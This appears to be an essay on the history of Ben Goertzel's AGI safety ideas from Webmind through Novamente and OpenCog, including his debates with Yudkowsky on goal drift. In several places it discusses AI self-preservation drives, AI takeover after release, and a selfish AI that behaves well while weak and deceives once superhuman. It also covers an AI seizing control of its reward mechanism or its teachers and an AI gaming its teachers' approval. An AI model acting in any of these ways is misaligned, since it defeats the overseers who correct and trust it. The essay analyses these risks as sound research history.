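Meanwhile the dot-com companies that might have bought the classifier were laying off staff. An overseas media company had agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation. According to Webmind Inc.'s bankruptcy notice, the investor pulled out while it was arranging to wire the money. Siciliano's associates offered a rescue, but a large part of it fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news.

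The layoffs went on for about a month. Goertzel and the other technical executives would spend two days agonising over which of their friends to dismiss, then have to do it again a week or two later. The Brazilian engineers, who had heard only vaguely about the trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day. The company closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel did not include safety among the cuts he described or the many mistakes he listed, which included weak marketing, learning too late to charge for consulting, and scattering staff around the world. The bankruptcy notice covers the products, the investor's withdrawal and the engineers still at work, but not safety. These omissions are limited evidence, since both documents are about money and Goertzel was looking for more funding.

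At the end of his essay, he wrote that if no new investor appeared, the team might finish the machine in their spare time and release it on the net "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the music-sharing service. This was partly a joke, but six months earlier he had expected selfish Webminds to take over if they were released without control onto a net that nobody owned. He had never promised to avoid such a release.

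### What outlived the company

After the bankruptcy, the New Zealand office planned to rebuild the text classifier and sell it, and the market predictor continued in a small hedge fund with its own backers. One programmer went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself and said it would take three months. A few dozen people, most of them Brazilian, kept working on the AI engine without pay.

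The April notice had predicted a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells off a company's assets. By 23 June the plan was Chapter 11, which is normally used to reorganise a company under court supervision, and an unnamed large firm was preparing to bid with Siciliano for the intellectual property. Goertzel (2001) explained this to SL4 in *Cognitive Bioscience*, while asking its members to invest in a new company that would analyse genetic data. He offered the future owners of Webmind's designs and code a share of the new company in return for permission to use them. The size of the share was still under negotiation, and he mentioned no condition on how anyone might use the technology.

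Eight days after Yudkowsky published the finished treatise with Goertzel's endorsement, Goertzel wrote to the mailing list whose members cared most about AI risk. He answered five questions for prospective investors, but none was about Friendliness. One was how the new company would help bring about real AI and the Singularity, and he replied that its profits would pay for more ambitious work. He conceded that Webmind "never had a credible business model".

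He also set up a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, for people who preferred to donate. It took over the Webmind name and hoped to raise $500,000 by the end of August 2001 so it could put a "baby" Webmind on its website by the following March.

The compassion scheme became more specific after the company closed. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), an overview, is dated April but was evidently revised later, since it refers to the two months since the closure. It lists three things that would make the baby Webmind happy: the happiness of the humans interacting with it, discovering interesting things, and receiving rewards from a button on the screen. The developers would adjust this definition of happiness by hand as the system matured, and eventually automate the adjustments.

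In October he had written that Webminds' happiness would depend on whichever actors they dealt with, and he mostly discussed other Webminds. The new version put people first, but users were to enter their emotions through on-screen controls, so a Webmind might have learned to make people report happiness rather than feel it. The design also took no account of anyone who was not using the program.

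Adjusting the AI by hand depended on a slow takeoff. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel imagined a Friendly AI that would slowly grow more intelligent while still operating within a human economy. The 2001 overview likewise predicted that AI would take years to reach superhuman intelligence. Goertzel mentioned Yudkowsky's Friendly AI in the overview, but summarised it as a part of the code that stays fixed while the AI rewrites the rest. Yudkowsky had put much more weight on an AI's willingness to accept corrections to its goals. Goertzel adopted neither version for Webmind.

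The ideas survived because Goertzel and several colleagues took them to Novamente. By May 2002 he was writing an essay on AI morality (Goertzel, 2002). He argued that the programs then in use were too primitive for their morality to matter, but that AGI would change this. No known document obliged him, or whoever bought the code, to do anything about AI morality.

Webmind had hardly any safety commitment for the bankruptcy to destroy. Even the company's critics seem to have remembered other promises. The blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008) mocked Webmind's "fabulous promises", meaning its promises of a thinking machine. Goertzel's forecast that AI would not turn evil by itself is untested, since no Webmind ever became capable enough to test it. The compassion scheme is untested for the same reason, and its most definite version dates from after the closure, so the bankruptcy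 cannot have cancelled it. The company did lose about 45 paid AI developers and the mailing list on which they argued about morality. Those arguments had not led to a firm policy in more than three years of business, though they might have if Webmind had survived.

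## Novamente: friendliness written into the design

Goertzel went further on safety with Novamente than he had at Webmind. Within a year of Webmind's bankruptcy, he had described where a safety goal would sit in the program, how the program would keep pursuing it, and why he doubted the goal would last.

He did this partly because Yudkowsky had asked him to. Both men thought a self-improving AI might one day escape human control, and wanted it to value people if it did. They disagreed about whether concern for people could be the AI's top goal and remain so while the AI rewrote itself.

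### A goal node for Friendliness

Novamente stored its knowledge as a network of nodes and links. A node could stand for a thing, a concept, a feeling or a goal, and a link for a relation between two nodes. Each node also had a level of activation, roughly how much attention the system was giving it. Yudkowsky wrote in a critique of the design that when the system thought about cats, it formed a proposition containing a cat symbol, and the symbol's activation rose.

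On 8 March 2002, Goertzel sent SL4 *Novamente goal system*, a first draft explaining how such a network could hold Friendliness. He had typed it moments earlier while editing a chapter of a book about Novamente. The main component was a goal node named MaximizeFriendliness.

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only thing the AI values for its own sake. The AI keeps itself running, for example, only because it predicts that this will help it to be Friendly, and it would lose interest in survival if the prediction changed. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of this kind. Goertzel thought programmers could get much the same effect with two settings:

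1. They would constantly pump activation into the MaximizeFriendliness node, so that the system never stopped attending to it.
2. They would encourage the system to form "inheritance links" from its other goals to this node. An inheritance link marks one thing as a kind of another, as a link from "cat" to "animal" would, so a goal with such a link becomes a subgoal of Friendliness.

Suppose the system had the goal of finding a gene for a biologist. If that goal were linked to Friendliness, the system would treat finding the gene as one way of being Friendly. As more goals acquired such links, the network would come to resemble Yudkowsky's hierarchy.

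The resemblance would still be imperfect, because the settings encouraged links without requiring them. A goal that never acquired a link could presumably keep competing for the system's attention. Constant activation would also keep the system focused on Friendliness even if its concept of Friendliness was wrong. The draft makes only a weak claim about the design, because Goertzel described what programmers could set and did not say that every Novamente would run with these settings.

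Goertzel gave more space to the ways the scheme could fail. An AI might modify itself to be more Friendly but make a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then judge the next modification less well. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. The AI's concept of Friendliness might also shift gradually through modifications that had all apparently succeeded.

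Programmers could also try giving the AI the goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness fixed. Goertzel expected this to be very difficult, because every concept in a network gets its meaning from its connections to the others. The Friendliness node could stay the same while the nodes around it, such as those for harm or consent, came to mean something else. A superhuman Novamente might find a way to prevent this, but perhaps only after its idea of Friendliness had drifted from its programmers'.

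His tentative remedy was to have Novamente live among humans. People who talk to each other often tend to keep the same meanings for their words, so a Novamente that lived among Friendly humans might keep a human notion of Friendliness. He admitted that he could not show this would work. The remedy would probably also need a slow takeoff, since a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than people would talk with them very little between redesigns.

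### Easy and hard values

Two months later, in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) moved Friendliness out of the centre and built Novamente's values around a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the chemical and electrical signals that carry pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. Some activities would satisfy it immediately and others only after a long time, so the system would have to invent many subgoals, most with no obvious connection to pleasure. Goertzel reserved "happiness" for a complicated pattern of activity across the whole mind.

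The system's values would therefore depend on what satisfied the PleasureNode. Goertzel divided the values he wanted into Easy and Hard ones, by how readily a programmer could wire them in. The Easy values included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, preserving old patterns that had proved valuable, and keeping itself healthy. A program can measure all of these mathematically. The Hard values concerned life and the happiness of people and other creatures, and a young AI has no concept of either.

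The 2001 plan for a "baby" Webmind had avoided this difficulty by having users report their emotions through on-screen controls. Goertzel wanted Novamente to grow its own concept of happiness, so at first programmers would have no such concept to connect to the PleasureNode. Once it formed, it would be spread over a great many nodes and links. Programmers would struggle to find it and might distort it by attaching anything to it. Goertzel also thought the system was fairly likely to undo such an attachment when it next modified itself.

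Goertzel therefore expected to teach the Hard values. The teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was in the presence of living things or happy people. The system would need good vision and hearing, and some equivalent of the circuitry that lets people read faces. Otherwise, he warned, it could reach superhuman intelligence without learning to tell whether a person was happy, and might devote itself to mathematics or weather data instead.

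This plan shared a weakness with the one for the baby Webmind, and better sensors would not fix it. The system might learn to value whatever its teachers did to deliver the pleasure, and a clever system could then try to take control of the mechanism or the teachers. An AI with Yudkowsky's external reference semantics would have less reason to do this, because it would treat such feedback as evidence about what it should value.

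Goertzel put the abstract values on top because he believed that minds organise themselves as a "dual network", in which more abstract concepts sit above more concrete ones and control them. He considered "Be good to humans" too concrete for the top because it concerns a single species. An AI with that value on top would have its hierarchy upside down, and he expected self-modification to reverse the order before long. A value such as "value life" could go at the top, and the AI could learn to value human life as a special case.

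He cited human morality as support. Almost all cultures value human life but disagree strongly over capital punishment and abortion. He expected that in machines, too, general values would persist while the rules derived from them varied.

On 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) objected to the theory in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, arguing that Goertzel had confused two hierarchies. "Furniture" stands above "chair" because it is more general, but a higher goal is the reason for a lower one and need not be more general. He thought that most goals concern things of middling generality, which psychologists call basic-level categories. A chair is one, because people can picture a chair and know how to sit on it, but nobody can picture furniture in general. He saw no great difficulty in keeping even a highly abstract Friendliness stable, provided that it stayed connected to concrete concepts and the AI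 kept getting feedback, if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

Yudkowsky seems to be right about the two hierarchies. A parent may save money for decades for one particular child, and the child's concreteness doesn't make the goal unstable. But this only answers Goertzel's special objection to putting kindness on top, and a goal in any position still has to survive the rewriting.

Goertzel also proposed something close to a rule in the essay, writing that, from a moral point of view, AGI architectures that do not allow any wiring-in of basic values "should be avoided". He allowed an exception if, as the engineering advanced, wiring-in really seemed to be impossible for reasons nobody could yet foresee. The rule would therefore stop applying if following it meant giving up AGI. He didn't expect to need the exception, since logic-based systems, neural networks and hybrids like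 Novamente all seemed to allow some wiring-in. He also thought that an architecture without it would not necessarily lead to disaster, because teachers might supply all the values. The advice was addressed to the whole field and required no change to Novamente. As far as the record shows, he never had to turn down a promising design because of it.

### Whether a goal can survive self-modification

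Goertzel had worried about value drift before Novamente existed. In January 2001 he told Yudkowsky, in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), that he guessed even AIs programmed to be warm towards humans might end up indifferent to them. Yudkowsky asked what forces would push them that way. By May 2002 Goertzel was writing that nobody had the science to estimate how likely a Friendliness goal was to fail under self-modification. Yudkowsky apparently thought the chance was fairly low, while Goertzel thought it was extremely high.

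Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 on 3 May about whether the goals of a self-modifying mind would stay stable. Goertzel compared such a mind to the weather. Forecasters had relied on rough arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and Goertzel suspected that intuitions about goal systems were no better. He thought the proper study of their stability would probably have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because a mind makes choices. He argued that anyone who saw self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that make it more than that, and so could not build a Friendly AI.

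Neither man put numbers on the disagreement, but invented ones show how much depends on it. If the chance of corrupting the goal is *r*₁ at the first modification, *r*₂ at the second and so on, the chance that the goal is intact after *n* modifications is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *rₙ*).

| Chance that a modification corrupts the goal | Goal intact after 100 | After 500 | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
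| 1% every time | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving each time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30% at first, halving each time | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1% at first, then ½, ⅓, ¼ … of that | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |

The top row is close to what Goertzel feared. He assumed that greater intelligence might not make rewriting much safer, because each major rewrite disturbs the whole web of concepts that gives the goal its meaning. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI that wants to keep its goal will get better at keeping it. That puts him nearer the second row, where the risks add up to only 2% however long the process continues. In the last row the risk also falls at every step, but so slowly that the goal is certain to fail eventually. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires the risk to fall quickly as well as steadily.

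The third row relates to Goertzel's point that a technique for preserving goals might arrive too late. If the AI modifies itself clumsily at first, most of the damage to its goal comes in the first two or three modifications. Once it became more skilled, it would preserve whatever goal it had by then.

Yudkowsky could reply that corruption need not be permanent, since his AI was meant to accept corrections. If each modification had a 1% chance of corrupting a sound goal and a 50% chance of repairing a corrupted one, about 2% of the AI's versions would have a corrupted goal in the long run. But repair requires someone to notice the fault and the corrupted AI to still accept correction. If the AI is powerful enough, even one corrupted version may also do too much harm.

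Ordinary engineering can help protect an AI's stored goals from random damage. *AGI and Lock-in*, a later study of how AGI might keep institutions stable over long periods, discusses digital error correction as a way to preserve complex goals. Keeping three copies of a goal and taking a majority vote would cut a 1% risk of random damage to about 0.03%, if the copies fail independently. But Goertzel worried mainly that the AI's understanding of a goal would change while the stored goal stayed the same. Extra copies wouldn't prevent that, because the AI would misread all three in the same way.

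Putting numbers on Goertzel's ranking of values also suggests a problem. If each modification had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the Easy values and a 1% chance of corrupting the Hard ones, then after 500 modifications the Easy values would survive with probability 0.61 and the Hard ones with probability 0.007. The most likely result would be a machine that still valued new patterns but had no particular interest in people. Goertzel thought that suitable abstract values at the top would help to hold the Hard ones in place and give them "at least a prayer of survival". He offered no evidence for this beyond the dual network theory, and he called the whole essay speculation.

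An experiment could in principle settle the disagreement between the two men. Researchers would let a system modify itself many times and check after each modification whether it still judged a fixed set of cases as the original had. They would measure whether, and how fast, errors became rarer as the system became more capable. Goertzel was counting on experiments of roughly this kind.

Yudkowsky did not trust tests on weaker systems, and in a later email argument he explained why to Goertzel. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is rational self-interest and therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, cooperating serves its interests, so it appears to be learning good behaviour and tests look fine. When it becomes much more intelligent than people, cooperating no longer serves its interests, and by then it is capable of deception.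 Goertzel agreed that this could clearly happen, but said he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that gave even a rough probability for it. Yudkowsky conceded that his confidence rested on a theory he had not published.

Goertzel could hardly defer to a theory he had never seen. But Yudkowsky's example is a serious problem for him, because he planned to learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, and in the example he would learn the wrong lesson from the young AI. Yudkowsky could make that point without knowing the probability.

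Goertzel returned to the question in August 2008, when he tried to formalise "goal drift" and warned readers that, despite the equations, he had proved nothing (Goertzel 2008). Twelve years later, Goertzel (2020) tentatively concluded that the risk depended on the kind of AGI. The goals of an extremely powerful AGI, produced by a long series of intelligent self-modifications, might stay approximately the same in spirit. But he knew of no reason to expect AGIs with human-like goals, which he thought would probably come first, to avoid radical drift. This view, which places most of the danger in the early AGIs, is close to the third row of the table.

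### How much of it was running

Goertzel wrote in the present tense that Novamente's PleasureNode "is wired" to respond to the Easy values. He also reported that his team had found it necessary to give prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy, because an early system has to recognize immediately that using up all its memory is bad, without having to work out that a crash would be bad for other beings in the long run. In theory he would have preferred no built-in drive for self-preservation, and he thought programmers might be able to remove it later. Self-preservation is the only value in the essay for which he described a result from working software.

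The Hard values depended on recognising life and human emotion. Novamente had no means of doing either in 2002, and Goertzel was postponing that work for at least a couple of years. This was probably a reasonable order in which to build things, but it meant that kindness could not be built in until the necessary sensors existed.

The delay lasted longer than Goertzel had hoped. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted*, posted in December 2004, Goertzel (2004) forwarded to SL4 an appeal for $80,000. The money was meant to help the team reach its next major milestone by the end of 2005, a Novamente that would control a body in a simulated world and talk to other agents there. The team was still funding its research mainly with narrow-AI products, which Goertzel said was "not the right way to build a thinking machine". In March 2005 Goertzel (2005) described the module for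 probabilistic reasoning as a prototype. It could handle simple common-sense problems if people gave it facts in a simple enough form, such as a relation stating that Ben likes the Dead Kennedys.

A system at this stage could not have learned compassion from happy faces, and it was far from being able to redesign itself. No source from these years describes a working MaximizeFriendliness node, though a prototype could have contained one that went unmentioned. The claims about drift remained untested because nobody built the self-modifying AI needed to test them.

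### Research first, then decide

Goertzel's next long treatment of the subject, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), appeared in February 2004 and was less about people. He used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in life and mind brought about by technology, whether fast or slow. He saw two main options. One was an "AI Big Brother", a stable AI that would watch over humanity and stop anyone from building dangerous technology. The other was an "AI Buddha" that would improve itself without limit, guided by a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He preferred the AI Buddha, though he considered it riskier.

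Goertzel's principle was to maximise happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included choice because happiness and growth alone would probably not favour keeping the human race, which is far from maximally happy and uses matter that an AI could use better. But the AI was to weigh choice against the other two values. When two beings wanted incompatible things, it should side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. A person would presumably often lose a dispute with a superintelligence under this rule. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now.

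Ben Goertzel said that Novamente could have joy, growth and choice as explicit goals and embody them in its ordinary operations. The system could reward its concept-creation processes for concepts that contained a lot of new pattern, or that tended to produce pleasant feelings when the system thought about them. It could reward logical inference in the same way. He argued that choice was already present because Novamente consisted of many semi-autonomous agents that made their own decisions within limits set by the whole.

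The argument about choice is the weakest. A mind made of independent agents need not respect the wishes of anyone outside it, just as a company can give its departments freedom and still treat its customers badly. The rewards for new patterns would be easier to build, but they would not directly benefit people either.

Goertzel had changed the design claim twice in two years, from a Friendliness node kept constantly active, to abstract values with kindness taught beneath them, to joy, growth and choice throughout the system. He published his reasons each time, so the claim counts as revised. Each revision made the place of human beings in the design less secure. He would have called the changes more realistic, since he expected a rule like "Be nice to humans" to disappear anyway as the system modified itself.

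At the end of the essay, he recommended that researchers first study AI below the human level, as fast and as carefully as they could. They should then present their findings to the public and educate as many people as possible, so that the decision could draw on many informed judgements. If self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous, they should build the AI Big Brother and proceed very slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with the alternatives, they should create AGI as fast as possible and teach it their chosen ethics.

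This is the nearest thing to a promise about conduct in the known writings about Novamente. It includes a pause for public discussion before the dangerous step, and Goertzel said he opposed a single person or "tiny research team" taking such a matter into its own hands. He thought it most ethical to persuade people that the risk was worth taking, and rejected deceiving them or going ahead against their will. These statements suggest that he intended to act this way himself.

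But he wrote it as advice about what "we" should do, and he did not say that Novamente LLC would wait for anyone. He did not specify which experimental results would count as too dangerous or who would decide, and he left the method of deciding to another essay. He also wanted the research done reasonably fast in case people got dangerous nanotechnology or genetic engineering first, which was a reason not to wait. His one firm first-person assurance was that "in practical terms" he would never act against his own species. The assurance was sincere enough, but it is hard to apply to someone who believes he is helping the species.

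A search found no promise by the company to pause before self-modification, to submit its design to outside reviewers or to limit what a prototype could do, though a record of one may have been lost. If the 2004 plan was a promise, it was never tested, because Novamente didn't reach the stage when the public was to be consulted.

### Yudkowsky's judgement

In the email argument about selfish AI, Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he need not stop work on Novamente and should only accept that he was not ready to create a superhuman AI yet. As a test, Yudkowsky proposed that if Goertzel could not see how his approach to teaching morality would end in disaster when applied to AIXI, a simple mathematical model of an ideal agent, he should admit that it was inadequate for Novamente too. Goertzel replied that he had no time that week for hours of thought about AIXI. He had a funding meeting in half an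 hour and a genetics paper to finish, and pure AGI work took up only about 30% of his time. He added that his team understood Novamente far better than he understood AIXI.

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that if he did not believe this he would be working for Goertzel that instant.

Yudkowsky's 2005 judgement is about a finished Novamente, and he had long doubted that the design was any good. In May 2002 he had told Goertzel that "you're doing everything wrong", meaning that Novamente had the wrong components for a mind and the wrong levels of organisation. His objections then were about how thought works, not Friendliness. The 2005 judgement is a forecast, as untested as Goertzel's hopes for the PleasureNode. Years later Yudkowsky said that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Asked how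 much of this was confidence in Goertzel's thinking and how much was a belief that he would not succeed, Yudkowsky said it was entirely "perceived impotence".

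## From Novamente to OpenCog and SingularityNET: new funders and revised claims

Novamente's finances gave Yudkowsky some reason to doubt that Goertzel would ever finish it. Goertzel received $100,000 from Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2001 and didn't get another AGI grant until 2008. In between, Novamente supported itself by writing software for companies and government agencies. A sister company, Biomind, used machine learning to find patterns in genetic data, a business similar to the one Goertzel had proposed to investors after Webmind closed.

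This client work kept the team together but took up much of its time. If 30% of that time went to pure AGI work, the figure Goertzel had mentioned to Yudkowsky, ten years at Novamente would include about three years of it. Goertzel's plan for teaching compassion required a system that could read faces and hold a conversation, and a client who wanted genes analysed needed neither ability.

Virtual pets suited the plan better, since a pet in an online world has a body and goals and can learn from the people around it. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Goertzel showed a dog in Second Life playing with two female avatars controlled by Brazilian programmers. He used the scene to explain a language problem that the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought was too elementary for such a grand occasion. Goertzel had called his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and he now said he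 had seven years left. He had always made the deadline conditional on people really trying. He ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

### The Singularity Institute backs OpenCog

In 2008 Goertzel launched OpenCog from Novamente as an open-source project, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. The Singularity Institute, an unlikely patron, co-founded the project and helped to fund it. The institute also made him its Director of Research, a post still listed among his past jobs in the introduction to a 2020 interview with him.

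Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had written that a finished Novamente would kill everyone. In 2010 readers of LessWrong pressed him to explain the appointment, and he answered that he and Goertzel each thought the other "mostly harmless". One reader pointed out that Goertzel was also helping a friend, Hugo de Garis, to build an AI at Xiamen University in China. Yudkowsky replied that de Garis was "around two orders of magnitude more harmless than Ben". The same reader asked whether a post at the Institute would help Goertzel raise money for other dangerous projects, and Yudkowsky said he thought the reverse far more likely. He did not answer a further question about whether the appointment made the Institute look as if it didn't take AI risk seriously.

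The Institute also wanted to answer critics who had complained that it wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. So the arrangement did not require Yudkowsky or Goertzel to change his mind about safety, only to believe that the other would fail. No known document shows that the Institute attached a safety condition to its money, though the terms may not have survived.

### The "Scary Idea"

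In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010, Goertzel (2010) attacked the central belief of the organisation that had funded him. He accepted that AGI might threaten human survival but rejected the much stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its Friendliness would probably destroy humanity. He said he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself.

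Goertzel's version of the argument has two steps. First, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably go through a hard takeoff. Second, the takeoff would probably produce a superhuman mind whose design, like the "vast majority" of possible designs, doesn't fit complicated and fragile human values well enough for it to keep people around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises.

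Some invented numbers show how much rejecting them lowered his estimate of the risk. If each step has a probability of 80%, the chance of disaster is 64%. If a hard takeoff has a probability of only 20% and the second step stays at 80%, the chance falls to 16%. Disaster is then no longer probable, but the risk is still higher than most people would accept. Showing that the Institute had overstated its case would therefore not be enough to show that proceeding was safe.

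The second step looks more vulnerable. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, yet builders mostly produce houses, because they don't arrange bricks at random. Goertzel meant to design an AGI's goals and then teach it among people, so counting possible minds is a poor way to predict the one he would get. But builders know what a house is, while nobody had managed to define Friendliness. This reasoning is also in some tension with Goertzel's 2002 view that a Friendliness goal was extremely likely to fail as the system modified itself, since a mind could then start out close to human values and still end up among the "vast majority".

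In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its existing goals, because these help with nearly every goal it might have. His argument does not depend on random minds. If he was right, many carefully designed AIs would still compete with people for the same resources. De Garis thought a vastly superior mind would care for people roughly as much as people care for lesser creatures, while the AI researcher Mark Waser expected greater intelligence to bring greater cooperation.

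Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, joined the dispute in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a long list of agreements, including that AGI was likely this century and would need careful effort to turn out well. Muehlhauser suspected that they differed over how to reason in general. He favoured "technical rationality", by which he meant logic, probability theory, decision theory and what psychologists know about human error.

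Goertzel used probability in his own software but thought the Institute revered it too much. Cox's axioms, one standard justification for it, require that every route to a conclusion give the same estimate of its truth. He argued that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet this requirement. Muehlhauser answered that a finite mind can still approximate the ideal, and that science succeeded because it came closer to it than faith or tradition did. This seems a fair reply, though it leaves open which approximation a programmer should build.

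Goertzel and Muehlhauser came closer to the Scary Idea when they discussed goals. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, so a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. He still felt this goal was "stupid" and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked by whose standards it was stupid, since the machine would be pursuing its own goal whatever Goertzel thought of it.

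If very intelligent minds tend to abandon stupid goals, an AGI might improve morally as it grows, which would weaken the second step of the Scary Idea. Muehlhauser thought that goals and intelligence are independent, in which case intelligence offers no such protection. Goertzel admitted that he had no worked-out alternative, and his own definition, which he was using to guide his practical work, supports Muehlhauser's view.

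### Nine ways to improve the odds

In February 2012, Goertzel published a constructive answer to the Institute, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They argued that nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI. A proof would need large advances in mathematics and an exact definition of Friendliness. It might also need a formal description of the physical world, if the AGI's behaviour depended on its surroundings. They proposed instead to make a good outcome significantly more likely than not, but did not estimate by how much.

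Most of the nine proposals are advice to anyone building AGI. They count as claims or promises only where the two men said OpenCog had adopted them or would adopt them.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Kind of statement | Closest idea of Goertzel's in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the AGI the capacity for every kind of ethical knowledge | Ethics draws on remembered cases, habits, explicit principles and a sense of others' feelings | Design claim, partly about future work | Concepts and senses for the "Hard" values |
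| 2. Teach it ethics in stages | People reward and correct it in a shared game world | Conduct promise, worded as an intention | Teaching the Hard values |
| 3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | A few top goals govern much of what it does | Design claim | The MaximizeFriendliness node |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement slow, with people involved | It wants to consult others while changing itself | Design advice, with no promise to halt | Novamente living among humans |
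| 5. Connect it closely to the "global brain" | Many people train it online and help to settle its goals | Conduct advice | Contact with people as a guard against drift |
| 6. Help people with opposed views to reach agreement | Better online discussion produces values it can adopt | Advice to society | None |
| 7. Create a community of AGIs | Each can inspect and correct the others | Design claim about an unbuilt feature | None, though Webmind had its ostracism scheme |
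| 8. Advance the software and the ethics together | Researchers revise both at each stage | Conduct advice | Waiting for experiments on young AIs |
| 9. Build advanced AGI sooner | Work starts before better tools make it fast | Conduct, already under way | None |

The third proposal shows most clearly how far his position had moved. In 2002 he thought that "Be good to humans" was too concrete to last at the top of a goal system. By 2004 his aims were joy, growth and choice for the universe at large. Now he and Pitt wanted top goals that followed the principle of Friendliness to humans, and they interpreted joy and growth as human joy and human growth.

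Their reasoning about stability had also changed. Ten years earlier, Goertzel had worried that a goal could stay in place while its meaning drifted, because the meaning depends on the concepts around it. He and Pitt now recommended embedding top goals in a network of concepts, because this would make the goals harder to remove. The two effects may both be real, since a goal could resist removal and still come to mean something else. Nobody had yet run an experiment on a seriously self-modifying AI, so they had no new evidence for giving the reassuring effect more weight.

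The software then running had little to do with either view. OpenCog controlled characters in a virtual world. Their top goals included maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that these social motives were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". The design claim therefore described a structure that could one day hold Friendly goals.

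Under the second proposal, human players would teach these characters through conversation and example. The characters would also watch how people rewarded and scolded each other. The teachers were supposed to follow their own principles, and to explain sharing before justice. OpenCog would at first want its teacher's approval. As with the "baby" Webmind, a clever pupil might learn to win approval without learning ethics. Goertzel and Pitt responded to this problem by adding explanations, which should help if the pupil cares whether they are true.

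In the fourth proposal, Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGI to have a strong built-in wish to consult people and other AGIs while it changed itself. The proposal has no numbers, unlike the shutdown counter that Yudkowsky suggested in 2001. Goertzel and Pitt did not say how slow the changes had to be, or who would stop the system if it lost this wish.

Their fifth and sixth proposals concern whose values the AGI should adopt. Yudkowsky had suggested that software work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If Bob Jones often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent, the software would leave out his murderous wish because Bob himself would rather not have it. Goertzel's first scheme would have dropped the wish because few people share it.

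He and Pitt now preferred that people settle the matter themselves. Their model was the meetings where South Africans with bitterly opposed politics had worked through possible futures together as apartheid ended. They wanted a blend of views in which everybody could recognise enough of their own. They acknowledged that doing this for all of humanity before the first powerful AGI arrived would be a challenge, and in the meantime OpenCog's programmers would choose the goals.

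The community of AGIs in the seventh proposal would help only if its members developed at similar speeds. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that it offers no protection if one member has a hard takeoff and changes its ethics in the process. The members would also need to understand each other's thoughts, and nobody had yet written Psynese, the translation mechanism meant to allow this.

For the eighth, they considered an "AGI Nanny", much like the "AI Big Brother" of 2004. The Nanny would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. They saw no reason in principle why it should fail, but they did not know how it could come to power ethically.

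That left them with the ninth proposal, the most convenient one for people who want to build AGI. They argued that the same ideas take longer to develop on worse computers, so starting early leaves more time for work on ethics to keep up. If the price of computing halves every two years, an experiment that costs $1 million today will cost about $31,000 in ten years, and far more people will be able to run it. This is a reasonable argument for studying small systems early, but a weaker one for building advanced AGI early, because success would also bring the danger forward, and the extra time helps only if somebody spends it on ethics. Goertzel and Pitt themselves observed that the subject received little attention.

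It is also the only proposal they were clearly carrying out in full. They would probably have worked on OpenCog anyway, so doing so required no sacrifice and cannot count as keeping a commitment.

Goertzel and Pitt had no hope that governments would slow AGI development. They argued that officials could not tell dangerous research from ordinary software before an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that convinces the public that human-level AGI is near. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for telling the two apart. After such a moment, they thought, the technology would be so valuable that not every country would give it up, and cheating would be harder to spot than a nuclear test. Goertzel and Pitt relied on openness to provide some of the accountability that Hibbard had wanted regulators to impose on companies.

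### Does open source make AGI safer?

Goertzel and Pitt said their preference for open development was an intuition they could not prove. They were sceptical of self-appointed elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". A secret project could fall to a coup, a raid or a defector. They also cited the programmers' maxim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. Outsiders can criticise the theory behind a closed project but cannot find the line of code that fails to implement it.

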